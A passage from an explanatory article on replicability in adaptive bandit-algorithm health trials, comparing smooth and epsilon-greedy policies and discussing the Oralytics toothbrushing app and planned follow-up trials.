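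The average reward over both decisions is then −0.1 in one trial and −0.025 in the other, each with an ordinary 95 percent interval of only ±0.0044. Tossing a coin for every prompt would give an average of −0.0625, which is outside both intervals, so one team would report that the algorithm does worse than a coin and the other that it does better. More participants would not help, because one half is always slightly ahead. Thompson sampling has the same problem. In a very large trial of this kind, the share of people who get the second prompt is about equally likely to be anything from none to all.

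The algorithm in this example assumes that the effect of a prompt stays the same over time. Zhang and colleagues give another example in which effects are constant but the model has the wrong shape. The treatment helps people at both ends of a scale and harms those in the middle, but the algorithm and the later analysis both fit a straight line. The best straight line is flat, so chance tilts the fitted line up or down, and the algorithm then gathers more data on the treatment at the end where the line predicts more benefit. As a result, the estimated effect at the bottom of the scale is positive in some trials and negative in others. In simulations, these estimates varied almost as much across trials with a million participants as with 100,000.

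Such estimates would still converge to the true values if the models were correct. But health researchers often use simple models on purpose, and people do get tired of prompts.

### A definition for large trials

Zhang and colleagues call a bandit algorithm replicable if its policies in two independent repetitions of a trial become practically the same as the number of participants grows. Write π and π′ for the policies the two trials use at a given decision, and n for the number of participants in each. For every ε above zero,

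Pr[ the largest difference between π(a | s) and π′(a | s) exceeds ε ] → 0 as n → ∞

The largest difference is taken over all situations s and actions a, and the condition must hold even for the least favourable population considered.

The definition by Esfandiari and colleagues requires exactly the same actions in both runs, but lets the runs share their random numbers. Here each trial draws its own random numbers, so a participant's counterpart in the second trial will get prompts on different days, and only the probabilities have to agree. Stability, a related property that makes ordinary confidence intervals valid in long runs, concerns many decisions, whereas the definition used here concerns many people with a fixed number of decisions each.

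Limits on the probabilities are not enough to meet it, as the epsilon-greedy example shows. The difficulty is the jump from 0.2 to 0.8 when an estimate crosses zero. The remedy is a policy that changes gradually:

probability of a prompt = p + (1 − 2p)/(1 + e^(−s × estimated benefit))

Here p is the lower limit and s sets the steepness. With p = 0.2 and s = 10, chance in the first example would typically move the probability only to about 51 or 49 percent. Both trials would then give an average close to −0.0625. The steepness must not keep growing with trial size, or the curve turns back into a jump. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some further technical conditions, smooth policies with fixed limits make many standard estimates approach the same value in every large trial, with errors that follow the usual bell curve. The S-shaped curve in Oralytics serves the same purpose.

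A smooth policy also responds weakly to benefits. If a prompt's true benefit is 0.05, the formula sends it 57 percent of the time, while epsilon-greedy would soon send it 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy over 1,000 simulated trials in each setting. The table shows the average outcome, then how often a 95 percent interval contained the true value. The intervals for the smooth policy include a correction for shared learning.

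| Simulation | Smooth policy | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 people | 0.212 / 97.7% | 0.43 / 61.1% |
| Artificial, 1,000 people | 0.213 / 95.5% | 0.46 / 23.1% |
| Based on Oralytics, 100 people | 93.96 seconds / 94.8% | 94.1 seconds / 95.1% |

In the artificial setting, the smooth policy produced trustworthy intervals but lost more than half of the reward. Epsilon-greedy's intervals became less trustworthy in the larger trial because they narrowed faster than the results stabilized. In the setting based on real brushing, the smooth policy neither lost reward nor improved the intervals. Researchers usually can't know beforehand which setting they are in, which is a reason to accept a smooth policy where it loses so little reward.

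The theorem applies to very large trials in which everyone starts together. Oralytics had 79 participants who joined over several months. Zhang and colleagues expect their ideas to carry over to gradual recruitment but haven't proved it, so the simulations are a better guide for a trial of that size.

### What is known about the benefit to patients

The main aim of the first Oralytics trial, according to its registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, was to test whether a prompt improves brushing compared with no prompt. The trial needs no separate control group for this, because each participant got prompts on some occasions and not on others, with known probabilities. Trella and colleagues did not report this analysis with their results on the algorithm.

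The trial cannot show whether Oralytics improved people's brushing. Everybody received the app, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes, and people often brush more carefully when they know a toothbrush is recording them.

A follow-up trial with a control group is planned for 230 people, starting in January 2026 and finishing in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's registry listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Both groups get the recording toothbrush, but only one gets the coaching. The registered main outcome is how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to be dental health.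 Better brushing should improve dental health, but the main outcome does not measure this directly.

Researchers are also planning ADAPT, a trial that will follow 150 heart patients in rehabilitation for about 36 weeks. About half will get activity suggestions from a learning algorithm, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026). Before the algorithm starts learning, the app will send suggestions with probability 0.5, so the algorithm begins with some balanced data on each person.

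Gazi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has shown promise in recent trials of such apps. But comparing an app with ordinary care measures the effect of the whole app, not of the learning alone. If the Oralytics group brushes better in the follow-up, the reason could be the messages, the small rewards or the attention, and an app that decided at random whether to send each prompt might have done as well. To measure what the learning adds, some participants would have to get the same messages with fixed probabilities.

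Such a trial would need to be large. In the simulations based on the Oralytics pilot, people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 29 seconds. If learning added 3 seconds, a plain comparison of two groups would need about 1,400 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 115 in each group, learning would have to add about 11 seconds for the same chance of detection. Researchers could instead alternate each person between weeks of learned prompts and weeks of prompts decided by coin toss, much as Luo and colleagues alternated controllers by the day in their two buildings. That would need fewer people, but a participant who got annoyed in a coin-toss week might still be ignoring prompts in the next.
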